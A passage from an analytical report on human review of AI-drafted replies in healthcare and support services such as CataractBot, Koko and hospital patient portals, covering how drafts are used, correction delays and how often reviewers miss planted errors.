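Use was similar in New York, where *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff for most of a year. They used the drafts 19.4 percent of the time, and better instructions to the model raised the rate from 12 to 20 percent. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that staff never answered, and many drafts therefore only gave staff more to read.

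Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 messages that 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital sent over 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the draft in 529 cases, or 58 percent. But in 302 of those, the final message matched less than a tenth of the draft by the study's main test, which leaves 227 replies, a quarter of the total, that kept a meaningful part. A second measure of shared words gave a median overlap of 58 percent for the 302, so the main test may understate how much the clinicians kept. Clicking on a draft is also poor evidence that the clinician agreed with it.

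In one example from the study, a patient asked about sending a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft reply was to wait until three weeks after the symptoms, but the clinician told the patient to wait four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. Someone who had only checked the draft for obvious mistakes could easily have approved the three-week wait.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies. In one, clinicians at a hospital used 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing, compared with Caddy's 80 percent. The systems differ in many ways, but I suspect the reviewer's job explains much of the gap.

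A Caddy supervisor decides whether a draft is good enough for a colleague to use, while a doctor decides whether it says what they want to tell their own patient.

### Whether editing takes longer than writing

Hospitals hoped drafts would save time, but mostly they haven't. At Stanford, the average time from opening a message to sending the reply was 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 during it, not a significant change. In the Dutch study, clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who started from a blank page, but 19 seconds more reading first. The median totals were 153 and 157 seconds. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the two sets of messages may have differed in difficulty. In New York, patients waited 6.76 percent less time for an answer, although staff needed slightly more steps to send one.

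Clinicians may still find the work easier. At Stanford, clinicians' reported task load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and their exhaustion fell too. But only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and the study had no control group.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) at Dartmouth estimated how much of a model's draft a clinician would have to change. They collected 146,000 conversations from a hospital portal, used nearly all of them to train models, and tested the drafts on much smaller sets. For each test message, software compared the model's draft with a clinician's own reply, sentence by sentence. It counted anything only in the clinician's reply as an addition and anything only in the draft as a deletion.

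If the clinician's reply has five sentences, the draft has ten, and two match, the draft covers 40 percent of what the clinician wanted to say (its recall), and 20 percent of the draft is usable (its precision). The score is 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.27. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best commercial result, a close 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as 26 percent less editing. The calculation counts deleting a sentence the same as writing one, although deleting is much quicker, and it leaves out the time spent reading.

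Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reported that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't time anyone and left that to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts become substantially useful once physicians edit less than 30 percent of the content. He says physicians he works with report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

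For 40 messages, the researchers had independent replies from several clinicians. When they treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored 0.24, slightly below the best models. Clinicians disagree so much about what to write that even a competent colleague's draft would need heavy editing. The amount of editing is therefore as poor a measure of a draft's accuracy as the pass rate is.

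Some of the differences do matter for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, while models without special instructions did so in 2 percent. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Reviewers can easily overlook omissions like this one. Telling the models what good replies contain raised their rate of symptom questions to 26 percent.

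Most of the figures on live use come from GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and today's drafts should be considerably better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. Drafts from the hospital's standard software scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Those from a hospital-managed system using Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now well behind the best models, scored 4.39 and seemed to need much less editing, although this study didn't measure editing time either.

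As drafts improve, clinicians will probably send a larger share of them unchanged, which helps patients only if clinicians still notice the bad ones. In one study that Hu and colleagues review, about 7 percent of GPT-4's drafts for fictional cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. The Dutch system required clinicians to review every message before sending it, but software can only make them click to approve a message, not read it carefully. In one experiment, physicians missed many deliberately planted errors.

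### Koko, where the reviewers had no training

Koko is a free service on which people in distress receive encouragement and advice from other users. In October 2022 it let the people writing replies request a draft from a bot using OpenAI's GPT-3. They could edit the draft, send it unchanged or reject it. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the trial involved about 4,000 users and 30,000 messages. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, said that recipients rated messages written with the bot's help significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and that response times halved, to "well under a minute".

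Formally, this is approval before delivery, since a person approved every message. But a fellow user can judge whether a reply sounds kind, and probably can't judge whether it is safe to send to someone thinking about suicide. The writer also had less than a minute to read the original post, request the draft and decide what to do with it. The reports don't include how many drafts the writers edited or rejected, so we can't tell whether they were reviewing the drafts or just forwarding them. The ratings don't show this either, because a warm reply that leaves out a crisis line may still be rated highly.

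Koko withdrew the feature after a few days, but not because of any reported harm. Morris said the messages "felt kind of sterile" and that he could recognise the bot's formulaic style.

The public dispute began when Morris described the trial on Twitter in January 2023. Gizmodo reported that he wrote that it "didn't work" once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages, and that many readers concluded that Koko had deceived vulnerable people. Morris later said that "people" meant himself and his team. He also said that Koko explained the bot to users when they joined, and that each message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

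Even if that is right, it answers only part of the criticism. Recipients learn from a label that a machine helped write a message only after they have received it, and they have not agreed to take part in an experiment. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) reported that critics objected to the lack of informed consent and of prior review by an ethics board. Morris said the trial was exempt from informed consent. Gizmodo reported that a private company offering support outside formal medical care did not need ethics approval. According to Koko's website, most of its users were adolescents, which makes the exemption harder to defend ethically, even if the law allowed it.

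### What the differences mean for safety

| | Caddy | Hospital replies | Koko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | An experienced supervisor | The patient's clinician or a colleague | An untrained fellow user |
| Time | About four minutes from question to approved answer | Roughly three to four minutes of work, plus the wait in the inbox | Well under a minute |
| After a rejection | The adviser gets the supervisor's comments | The clinician writes the reply | The user writes the reply |
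| Does the recipient know? | The adviser does; the client may not | No settled practice | Yes, according to Koko |

All three services had someone who could answer without the model. The operator of a public chatbot must find experts to do this or leave users without an answer when a reviewer rejects a draft. If reading a draft takes one minute and writing an answer takes ten, a service that rejects one draft in five needs an average of three minutes of staff time per question, two of them for writing replacements. Approving a draft is much less work than rejecting it, so reviewers in a hurry have an incentive to approve drafts they should reject. An operator can weaken this incentive by passing rejected drafts to a different person.

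Telling recipients that AI was involved seems to do little harm. In a survey of 1,455 people that Hu and colleagues describe, participants preferred AI-drafted replies to physicians' replies, and knowing about the AI lowered their satisfaction only slightly. If Koko's messages did carry their label, the people who rated them highly could see it. Without a label, people often can't tell who wrote a reply. In another study, laypeople correctly identified the author about 65 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

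Disclosure protects recipients less than review does. A patient who knows that a model drafted the advice may ask a follow-up question or check the leaflet, but is no better at recognising a wrong dose. The stronger argument for disclosure is that people care who is speaking to them, especially when they have asked for comfort. Caddy's published principles require that clients always speak to a human and that advisers know when they are using generated information, but they don't require advisers to tell clients.

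### Which services can bear the delay

Replies often wait longer for a reviewer to become free than they spend being reviewed. Suppose one supervisor takes two minutes per draft on average, and so can handle 30 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, where questions arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average time from draft to decision is 1 ÷ (30 − *n*) hours when *n* questions arrive per hour. That is four minutes at 15 questions an hour, 20 minutes at 27, and an hour at 29. Fast approval therefore requires reviewers who are idle much of the time, and paying for that idle time is hard to justify.

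Approving each reply works best in written services that are already slow. A patient who writes through a portal expects to wait for a clinician, so approval adds almost nothing to the delay. Approval also suits letters that confirm advice after a conversation, because the client has already spoken to an adviser and a letter that arrives a day later is still useful. National Debtline, a British debt-advice service, now drafts such letters with AI, according to Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*.

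A delay of a few minutes is workable in a live conversation if another person keeps it going, as Caddy's advisers do. The service also needs enough supervisors during opening hours and should close when they go home. Deciding whether to approve replies first is harder when a chatbot answers patients directly. CataractBot's designers chose to have the eye hospital's chatbot send answers first and doctors check them afterwards.

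For a person in crisis, waiting for approval could be more dangerous than an imperfect reply. A service that requires approval can immediately send a message that experts wrote in advance, with an emergency number, while it finds a trained person to take over. If no trained person is on duty, it shouldn't have an untrained peer approve replies instead. A general chatbot with millions of users can't have people approve every reply quickly enough, but it could reserve approval for a narrow class of requests, such as changes to a prescribed dose, where a qualified reviewer is available and the user can safely wait.

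## Sending the reply first and checking it afterwards

It is hard to have every reply approved before it is sent when the only qualified reviewers spend their days operating. CataractBot, the WhatsApp service for cataract patients at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, answers at once and asks a doctor to check the answer later. The 2024 paper *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues) attributes this choice to interviews with six of the hospital's staff, who said that patients left waiting would phone repeatedly or look for advice online. If they are right, an unchecked answer drawn from the hospital's own documents mostly replaces an online search rather than a doctor's reply.

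### What 24 weeks of checking found

When a question arrives, the software finds the three most relevant passages in the hospital's documents, and the model (GPT-4) writes an answer from them or replies that it doesn't know. The patient sees the reply with a question mark, which changes to a green tick if the doctor approves the answer or a red cross if the patient should wait for a correction. Patient coordinators check answers about logistics in the same way.

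From December 2023 to May 2024, 318 patients and attendants (usually relatives) sent 1,992 messages, of which 1,797 were questions that needed checking. Reviewers checked 91.71 percent of the answers. They judged 84.52 percent of the medical answers and 69.46 percent of the logistical ones to be accurate and complete.

Those two accuracy figures leave out answers that got no verdict, and they count "I don't know" as an answer. The journal version of the study, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot*, separates the two kinds of reply:

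| Reply | Judged accurate and complete | Judged not | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, with an answer | 1,033 | 112 | 5 |
| Medical, "I don't know" | 32 | 83 | 3 |
| Logistical, with an answer | 266 | 62 | 78 |
| Logistical, "I don't know" | 16 | 62 | 45 |

Reviewers accepted 90 percent of the medical answers and 81 percent of the logistical answers that they judged, not counting replies of "I don't know". Nearly half of their 319 rejections were of "I don't know" replies, which are unhelpful but mislead nobody. The replies that matter for safety are the 174 real answers that reviewers rejected and the 83 that they never judged.

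Most of the rejected answers were probably not dangerous either. Doctors mainly added information, and only 7.80 percent of their medical corrections were factual. Many of those reflected a doctor's own preference. For instance, when asked whether a patient could eat oily food after surgery, the bot suggested the usual diet, but a doctor advised against oily food because it can cause coughing, which strains the eyes. Some of the additions may still have mattered a great deal, because leaving out information can also be dangerous.

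### How a correction reaches later patients

At eight every evening, a senior surgeon receives a spreadsheet of the day's corrected answers, decides which would be useful to other patients, and edits them where necessary. At three in the morning, the software adds the chosen answers to a document that the model is instructed to prefer over the others. Over the 24 weeks, the surgeon accepted 205 of the 290 answers reviewed and edited about half of those.

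The share of answers that reviewers judged accurate and complete rose from 65.60 percent in the first four weeks to 84.62 percent in the last four. Over the same period, the share of "I don't know" replies fell by 7.84 percentage points. Even if accurate and complete answers had made up for that entire drop, it would explain only about 8 points of the 19-point rise.

The rest could come from better answers, easier questions or more lenient reviewers, and the study had no comparison group to distinguish between these explanations. A doctor in the earlier pilot said that the answers had improved and that "I am mostly just saying yes". A doctor might say this because the bot had improved or because they had stopped reading closely. The hospital could find out by giving a mix of early and late answers to doctors who don't know the dates.

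Learning from corrections also spreads mistakes. During the pilot, the senior surgeon approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and the bot gave it to three people before anyone fixed it. When an entry in the documents is wrong, everyone who has received an answer based on it needs a correction. The operator can send those corrections only if the software records which entries each answer used. CataractBot already shows doctors the source documents for each answer, so keeping such a record should be easy.

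Doctors also disagreed with one another. One approved the answer that a patient could wash their hair ten days after surgery, another changed it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added the correction to the documents. From then on, patients might read "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and each doctor kept correcting the answers to fit their own view. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate section of the documents, so that patients get their own surgeon's advice. The hospital could instead settle on a single rule. One of its surgeons pointed out in a later study that a hospital would want all its doctors to give the same date for the first visit after an operation.

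A weakness in how CataractBot delivers corrections is that the doctor never sees the merged text that goes to the patient. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists from the same hospital group corrected some drafts by giving a newer model instructions and then looking at the revised text. For five of their 134 instructions, the model didn't do what they wanted. Told to remove the third sentence of an answer, for example, it deleted the second. The doctors could fix this because the screen highlighted every change. A note such as "wait 2 weeks" is harder to misapply than an instruction about the third sentence, so CataractBot's error rate may well be lower. Still, showing the doctor the merged text would take a few seconds and would catch this kind of error.

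### Questions that reviewers left open

Reviewers left 149 checks unfinished. Only 16 of these were for medical questions (1.26 percent of all medical questions), while 133 were for logistical ones (25.14 percent). In 131 cases, nobody gave a verdict. In the other 18, a reviewer marked the answer wrong but never sent a correction, despite the reminders. Those patients knew not to rely on the answer but were left waiting for the right one.

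Most of the neglected logistical questions came in a rush on the day before surgery, when patients wanted to know what time to arrive. The bot couldn't tell them because it had no access to the hospital's schedule. Some people kept trying, and each attempt added to the coordinators' queue. One attendant typed the question and then tapped nine of the bot's suggested questions, including one asking for the inpatient department's phone number.

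Sachdeva and colleagues attribute part of the neglect to incentives. A correction about washing hair can go into the documents and save work later, whereas an answer about one patient's arrival time helps nobody else. Reviewers therefore had the least reason to answer the questions that the bot was least able to answer by itself. Giving the bot access to the schedule would solve most of this, but it would reduce privacy somewhat. The designers had deliberately kept patients' records out of the system. Three of the pilot's participants were glad of this, but eight wanted more personal answers.

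The bot also couldn't connect a patient's answer with the earlier exchange, which made personal questions even harder to handle. Reviewers sometimes replied by asking for more detail, such as the patient's hospital number, and when the patient sent it, the bot replied that it didn't know. A service that lets reviewers ask questions needs a way to send them the answers.

### The hours before a correction

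A patient is exposed to a wrong answer from the time they receive it until they read the correction. At Sankara, reviewers took 160 minutes on average to judge an answer. When they rejected one, they typed the correction about a minute and a half later. Review times varied widely, and 51.74 percent of medical questions still had no verdict after three hours and so went to the second doctor.

Almost all of this time is spent waiting for a doctor to look at the answer. A doctor in the pilot estimated that checking an answer took 15 to 20 seconds. At 20 seconds each, checking all 1,797 answers would take seven people a total of ten hours over 24 weeks, and the corrections would add about eight more. But the doctors rarely looked at their phones on the two or three days a week when they operated. They did most of their checking at lunch or after four in the afternoon, and one had more than 5,000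 unread WhatsApp messages. Having one person on duty who looks at the phone every ten minutes would shorten the wait a lot, while making the checks quicker would barely change it.

How much a delay in correcting a reply matters depends on when the patient will act on it. Suppose that on a Monday, a week before cataract surgery, a patient asks whether they can eat on the morning of the operation, and the bot replies that they must have no food for six hours beforehand. A model made this mistake in the study by Sharma and colleagues. The rule suits a general anaesthetic, but most cataract patients have a local one, and the surgeon who corrected the draft asks for only two hours of fasting and allows a light breakfast. The patient loses nothing if the correction arrives three hours later, or even on Wednesday.

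Suppose a patient asks about sudden eye pain at nine in the evening, two days after surgery, and the bot replies that some discomfort is normal and that they should rest. Sudden pain can be a sign of infection inside the eye, an emergency in which a delay of hours can lead to loss of sight. At midnight the question goes to the second doctor. At three in the morning both doctors get a reminder, and at eight the question appears on a list of overdue checks. If neither doctor looks at a phone overnight, the patient will have followed bad advice for eleven hours before anyone checks it.

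This second reply is invented. When a patient in the pilot asked what to do about pain after the operation, the bot correctly told them to report to the doctor immediately. That patient was safe because the hospital's documents were good, and the later check contributed little.

In a service like this, every bad reply reaches the user unless a filter blocks it first, so the residual rate doesn't measure what the reviewers achieve. The share of wrong answers that patients act on before any correction arrives is more useful. It equals 1 − *ct*, where *c* is the reviewers' catch rate and *t* is the share of checks that come in time. The table uses Sankara's figures for *t* and an assumed catch rate of 90 percent, with perfect reviewers for comparison.

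| Wrong answer about | Checks in time | Acted on, if reviewers catch 90% | Acted on, if they catch all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet, a week before surgery | About 99% | 11% | 1% |
| Pain, if the patient can safely wait three hours | At most 48% | At least 57% | At least 52% |
| Pain, if the patient decides within minutes | Almost none | Nearly all | Nearly all |

More careful reviewers can reduce harm from the diet question, but even perfect reviewers would be too late for the pain question about half the time. Doctors may respond faster when they see the word "pain", though the published averages don't show whether they do, and they still have to see it first. For such a question, approving the reply before it is sent, which takes about four minutes with Citizens Advice's Caddy, would be far safer than sending it in nine seconds and checking it three hours later.

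How urgent a question is depends partly on when it is asked. A question about diet becomes urgent at six in the morning on the day of surgery, and 14.27 percent of the medical questions arrived the day before surgery. One attendant in the pilot complained that a check that takes more than two hours is useless for eye drops due every two hours. CataractBot bases its reminders on how long a question has waited, but it also stores each patient's surgery date and could use it to put the most urgent questions at the top of the doctor's list.

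### When a late check is enough

Replies should be sent before they are checked only if a wrong answer would do harm slowly enough that, when the correction arrives, the patient either hasn't acted on the answer or can still undo what they did. Operators should judge this by how long their slower checks take rather than by the average. If checks take 160 minutes on average but often run overnight, the operator should use late checking only for answers that can safely stay uncorrected until the next day.

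The operator also has to be able to reach the user. WhatsApp suits this because the correction appears as a notification on the phone used to ask the question. An anonymous chatbot on a website can't reach the user once they have closed the page. Even on WhatsApp, the correction may not reach the person who needs it. In the pilot, 12 of the 31 patients had no smartphone or no WhatsApp, and their attendants asked questions for them. One attendant described passing the answers on to the patient. If an attendant passes on an answer at breakfast and reads the correction at work, the patient still has the wrong advice.

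Finally, the user needs to see that nobody has checked the answer yet. Participants in the pilot found the question mark and the tick easy to understand, and one said that an elderly father had worked them out without help. The tick was easy to overlook, but a separate message announced each verification. The hospital's WhatsApp account also had a green tick, which showed only that the business was genuine, but a patient could easily mistake it for a doctor's approval.

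A mark protects people only if they wait for it to change. Some participants waited, or checked urgent answers on Google in the meantime. Neither study measured how many people acted on an answer before a doctor had judged it, so we don't know how much harm the late checks prevented. When sending corrections, an operator could ask a sample of users whether they had already followed the first answer.

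Four participants trusted the bot's unchecked answers less after a doctor had overruled one. Ramjee and colleagues regard this as a drawback and suggest that a service for something as serious as cancer might send only verified answers, though users might then look elsewhere. But some loss of trust is healthy here, because reviewers in the pilot rejected 29.4 percent of the answers. Seeing a red cross teaches patients that an answer still marked with a question mark may be wrong.

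### Newer services on the same software

The software behind CataractBot is open source, and *BYOeB*, its page for developers, recommends it for medicine and law. Microsoft's *HealthBots* lists two more services for patients, DRBot for people with a diabetic eye disease and OncoBot for cancer patients at a medical college in Manipal. Microsoft writes that experts review the bots' responses and give feedback, but it leaves out the most important part of the design for cancer patients, which is whether OncoBot answers them before or after the review.

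Ho and Jain report in *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop* that CataractBot has grown and now runs at three of Sankara's hospitals. Over 9 to 12 months, more than 3,000 patients have used it there, and more than 20 doctors have checked answers to over 10,000 questions. That is fewer than two questions per doctor per day on average, so the work is still manageable.

The bot now also reuses verified answers. When a question resembles an earlier one, the patient gets the answer that a doctor approved then and is asked whether it helps. Patients with common questions therefore no longer receive an unchecked answer and wait for a doctor to verify it. This is probably the best improvement on the original design, but it depends on a good match between the questions. Patients can tell whether an answer addresses their question but not whether it is right for them. Ramjee and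 colleagues had warned that reused answers should match the patient's demographics as well as the wording of the question. Sankara's surgeons also disagree about when patients may wash their hair, so an answer that one surgeon verified may contradict another's advice.

ASHABot differs most from the original. It serves India's ASHA workers, volunteers with three to four weeks of initial training who each look after the health of about 1,000 people. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that forwards only the questions it can't answer. Each one goes to several nurse-midwives, and the software sends back the answer most of them gave. If fewer than three give a relevant reply, or if the answers tie, it asks more nurse-midwives. The designers chose this because the nurse-midwives had too little time to check everything and, with 18 months of training, might individually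 be wrong.

In a test before launch, field workers and others put 374 questions to ASHABot. It answered 299 of them, and the testers judged nine of those answers inaccurate and 17 incomplete. Under the published rule, only the 75 questions it couldn't answer would go to people, not the 26 with faulty answers. Three of the nine errors came from inconsistencies in government documents, such as conflicting doses, which the team then fixed. The health workers came to treat the bot as an authority, partly because it told them when it couldn't answer. That is generally a good reason to trust a source, but it makes them less likely to doubt a wrong answer that sounds confident.

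Ho and Jain report that more than 11,000 ASHA workers had asked over 50,000 questions. Jain also says in their account that a pool of supervisors gets "every answer", so the rule may have changed since 2024. If it hasn't, nobody checks ASHABot's ordinary answers any more, and a health worker can get a late correction only if somebody happens to notice the mistake.

Sharma and colleagues propose that when a service has more replies than its doctors can check, nurses or patient counsellors check every answer and pass only the risky or unclear ones to a physician. This is practical, since nurses in some hospitals already answer patients' questions in group chats. It could also reduce the time patients are exposed to an unchecked reply more than a better model would, because a nurse at a desk can look at a question about pain within minutes, while the surgeon may be operating for hours.

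## Measuring how many bad replies reviewers let through

A nurse who checks chatbot replies protects patients only from the mistakes the nurse notices. Reviewers' catch rate, the share of bad replies they stop, is hard to measure in a live service because nobody knows for certain which replies were bad. Researchers therefore plant errors and count how many the reviewers miss.

Biro and colleagues measured how often physicians missed errors in drafted replies, in an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises it. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. For each of these four, at least 13 of the 20 physicians failed to correct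 the draft. The average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and only five physicians noticed the error.

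Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four others must have edited the reply but left the error in. An operator therefore can't assume that someone who edited a reply also checked it.

Afterwards, 18 of the 20 physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 15 considered them safe to use. Their trust had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts were fine. Biro and colleagues suggest that this was part of why the physicians missed errors, since people have little reason to stay alert when a tool is usually right.

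With only four errors, a different set could have produced a quite different catch rate. The physicians also knew that no real patient would read the replies, which may have made them less careful. But a real review shift would be harder in two respects. The physicians read 18 replies rather than 180, and 22 percent of their drafts contained an error, compared with 8.3 percent of the flagged replies in the worked example.

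### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In the Biro experiment, a physician who missed the ketoacidosis might have missed it even without a draft. No comparison group wrote replies without drafts, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem automation bias caused.

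A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, isolates the effect of wrong advice better. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictional patients in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three doctors then scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

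Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They were free to ignore the advice, though NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent consulted it.

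Sources attached to an answer can make this worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions alone. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches and cites medical literature. They judged whether the citations supported the answer and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, so the tool helped overall.

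In 48 decisions, however, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already half persuaded may have read the citations more generously. Still, the result matters for tools such as Caddy, which gives supervisors a draft with links. A supervisor who opens a link and finds a relevant page may conclude too quickly that it supports the draft.

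### When bad replies are rare

People also miss things more often when they are rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly with pictures, for instance by asking people to find weapons in X-ray images of luggage. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, people missed 30 percent of the targets, up from 7 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

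Part of the reason is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. They may also demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, or pay less attention to the features that identify one. Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security staff. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals failed to detect fake identity documents when these were rare.

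It is less clear how well this carries over to text. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, extended the idea to cybersecurity, where an attacker might exploit the human operator's weakness instead of attacking the software. But a chatbot reviewer has to do more than search for errors such as a wrong dose, which is a bit like looking for a knife in a suitcase. The reviewer also has to judge borderline cases, such as whether advice is too vague to be safe.

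Rarity can have the opposite effect on borderline cases. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes experiments in which people applied a category more broadly as clear examples became scarce, especially without feedback on whether they were right. Chatbot reviewers seldom get such feedback. As the model improves and bad replies become rarer, reviewers might therefore miss a larger share of the dangerous replies and reject a larger share of the harmless but slightly clumsy ones.

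If rarity does make harmful text easier to miss, a filter would probably help each reviewer catch a larger share of the harmful replies they see, because those replies are more common in the filtered queue. In the worked example, they are nearly 17 times as common in the queue as among all replies. The staffing figures don't include this benefit.

### Noticing what a reply leaves out

Most of the severe errors reported in *First, do NOHARM* were omissions, which a reviewer can notice only by knowing what the reply should have included. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes from recorded conversations, concludes that omissions may be particularly hard to find for this reason. It also reports that most of the errors were omissions. The software left out 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts, and 1.47 percent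 of the sentences in the notes were invented.

The Biro experiment gives only weak support for the idea that omissions are harder to catch. Fifteen physicians missed the child's ketoacidosis, but at least 13 missed the misspelled medicine, which was visible in the text. Four errors are too few to show whether omissions are harder to catch in general or these particular cases were hard.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent of AI-generated notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed three-quarters of the faulty notes, or the software may have flagged things that didn't matter. The definition of an error can by itself change the measured rate a lot. When other researchers ran one automated judge twice on the same 100 notes with different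 definitions of an invented statement, the rate went from 35.2 percent to 9.1 percent.

As the paper's title suggests, automated judges are also better at checking what a note contains than at noticing what it leaves out. An operator therefore can't assume that software will catch the omissions that human reviewers miss.

### Too little knowledge or time

A reviewer can also miss an error because they don't know the right answer. We can compare this with automation bias using the counts that Chanda and colleagues published. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physician's first answer was right in 48 of these and wrong in the other 44.

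| Physician's first answer, when CORA was wrong | Decisions | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| All | 92 | 31 | 61 |

The physicians ended with the right answer in 34 percent of these cases, close to the one-third of planted errors that Biro's physicians corrected, though the tasks differ a great deal and the similarity may be a coincidence. Of the 61 wrong final answers, only 17 came from physicians who abandoned a correct one, and the other 44 came from physicians who hadn't known the answer to begin with. Warning physicians about automation bias would not have helped with those 44, but sending the questions to someone who knew the subject better might have.

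Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The results were:

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
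|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. The more experienced readers did better mainly when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right. An operator who judged its reviewers only by their work on good drafts would therefore see no reason to pay for experienced ones.

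The effect of time pressure is less certain. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. This rate was the same with and without time pressure, but the mistakes seemed to be larger under pressure. The 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right, so the experts didn't necessarily catch 93 percent of the wrong suggestions.

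For text, lack of time probably matters most when a statement is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. A reviewer with two minutes can spot and block a reply that recommends 10 grams of paracetamol. Finding out whether a drug interacts with the four others in the patient's message takes longer, and approving the reply is the quickest way to reach the next one.

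### A case where human review worked well

There is also evidence that people catch most errors. Human review reduced the share of speech recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent, according to figures that O'Kane and colleagues quote. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that doctors at two American health care organisations had dictated in 2016.

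After the software produced each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and then the doctor who had dictated the note read and signed it. Zhou and colleagues compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Such errors in all 217 notes |
|---|---|---|
| From the software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
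| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed it | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91 percent, and the doctors then removed about half of what remained. The doctors' result is arguably closer to what a chatbot operator can expect, because they were checking fluent text that usually contained nothing wrong. They also had the advantage of having dictated the notes themselves. Even so, 16 signed notes contained the marks that transcriptionists use for an inaudible word, which the doctor was supposed to fill in. Noticing these marks takes no medical knowledge, so some doctors probably hardly looked at the notes before signing them.

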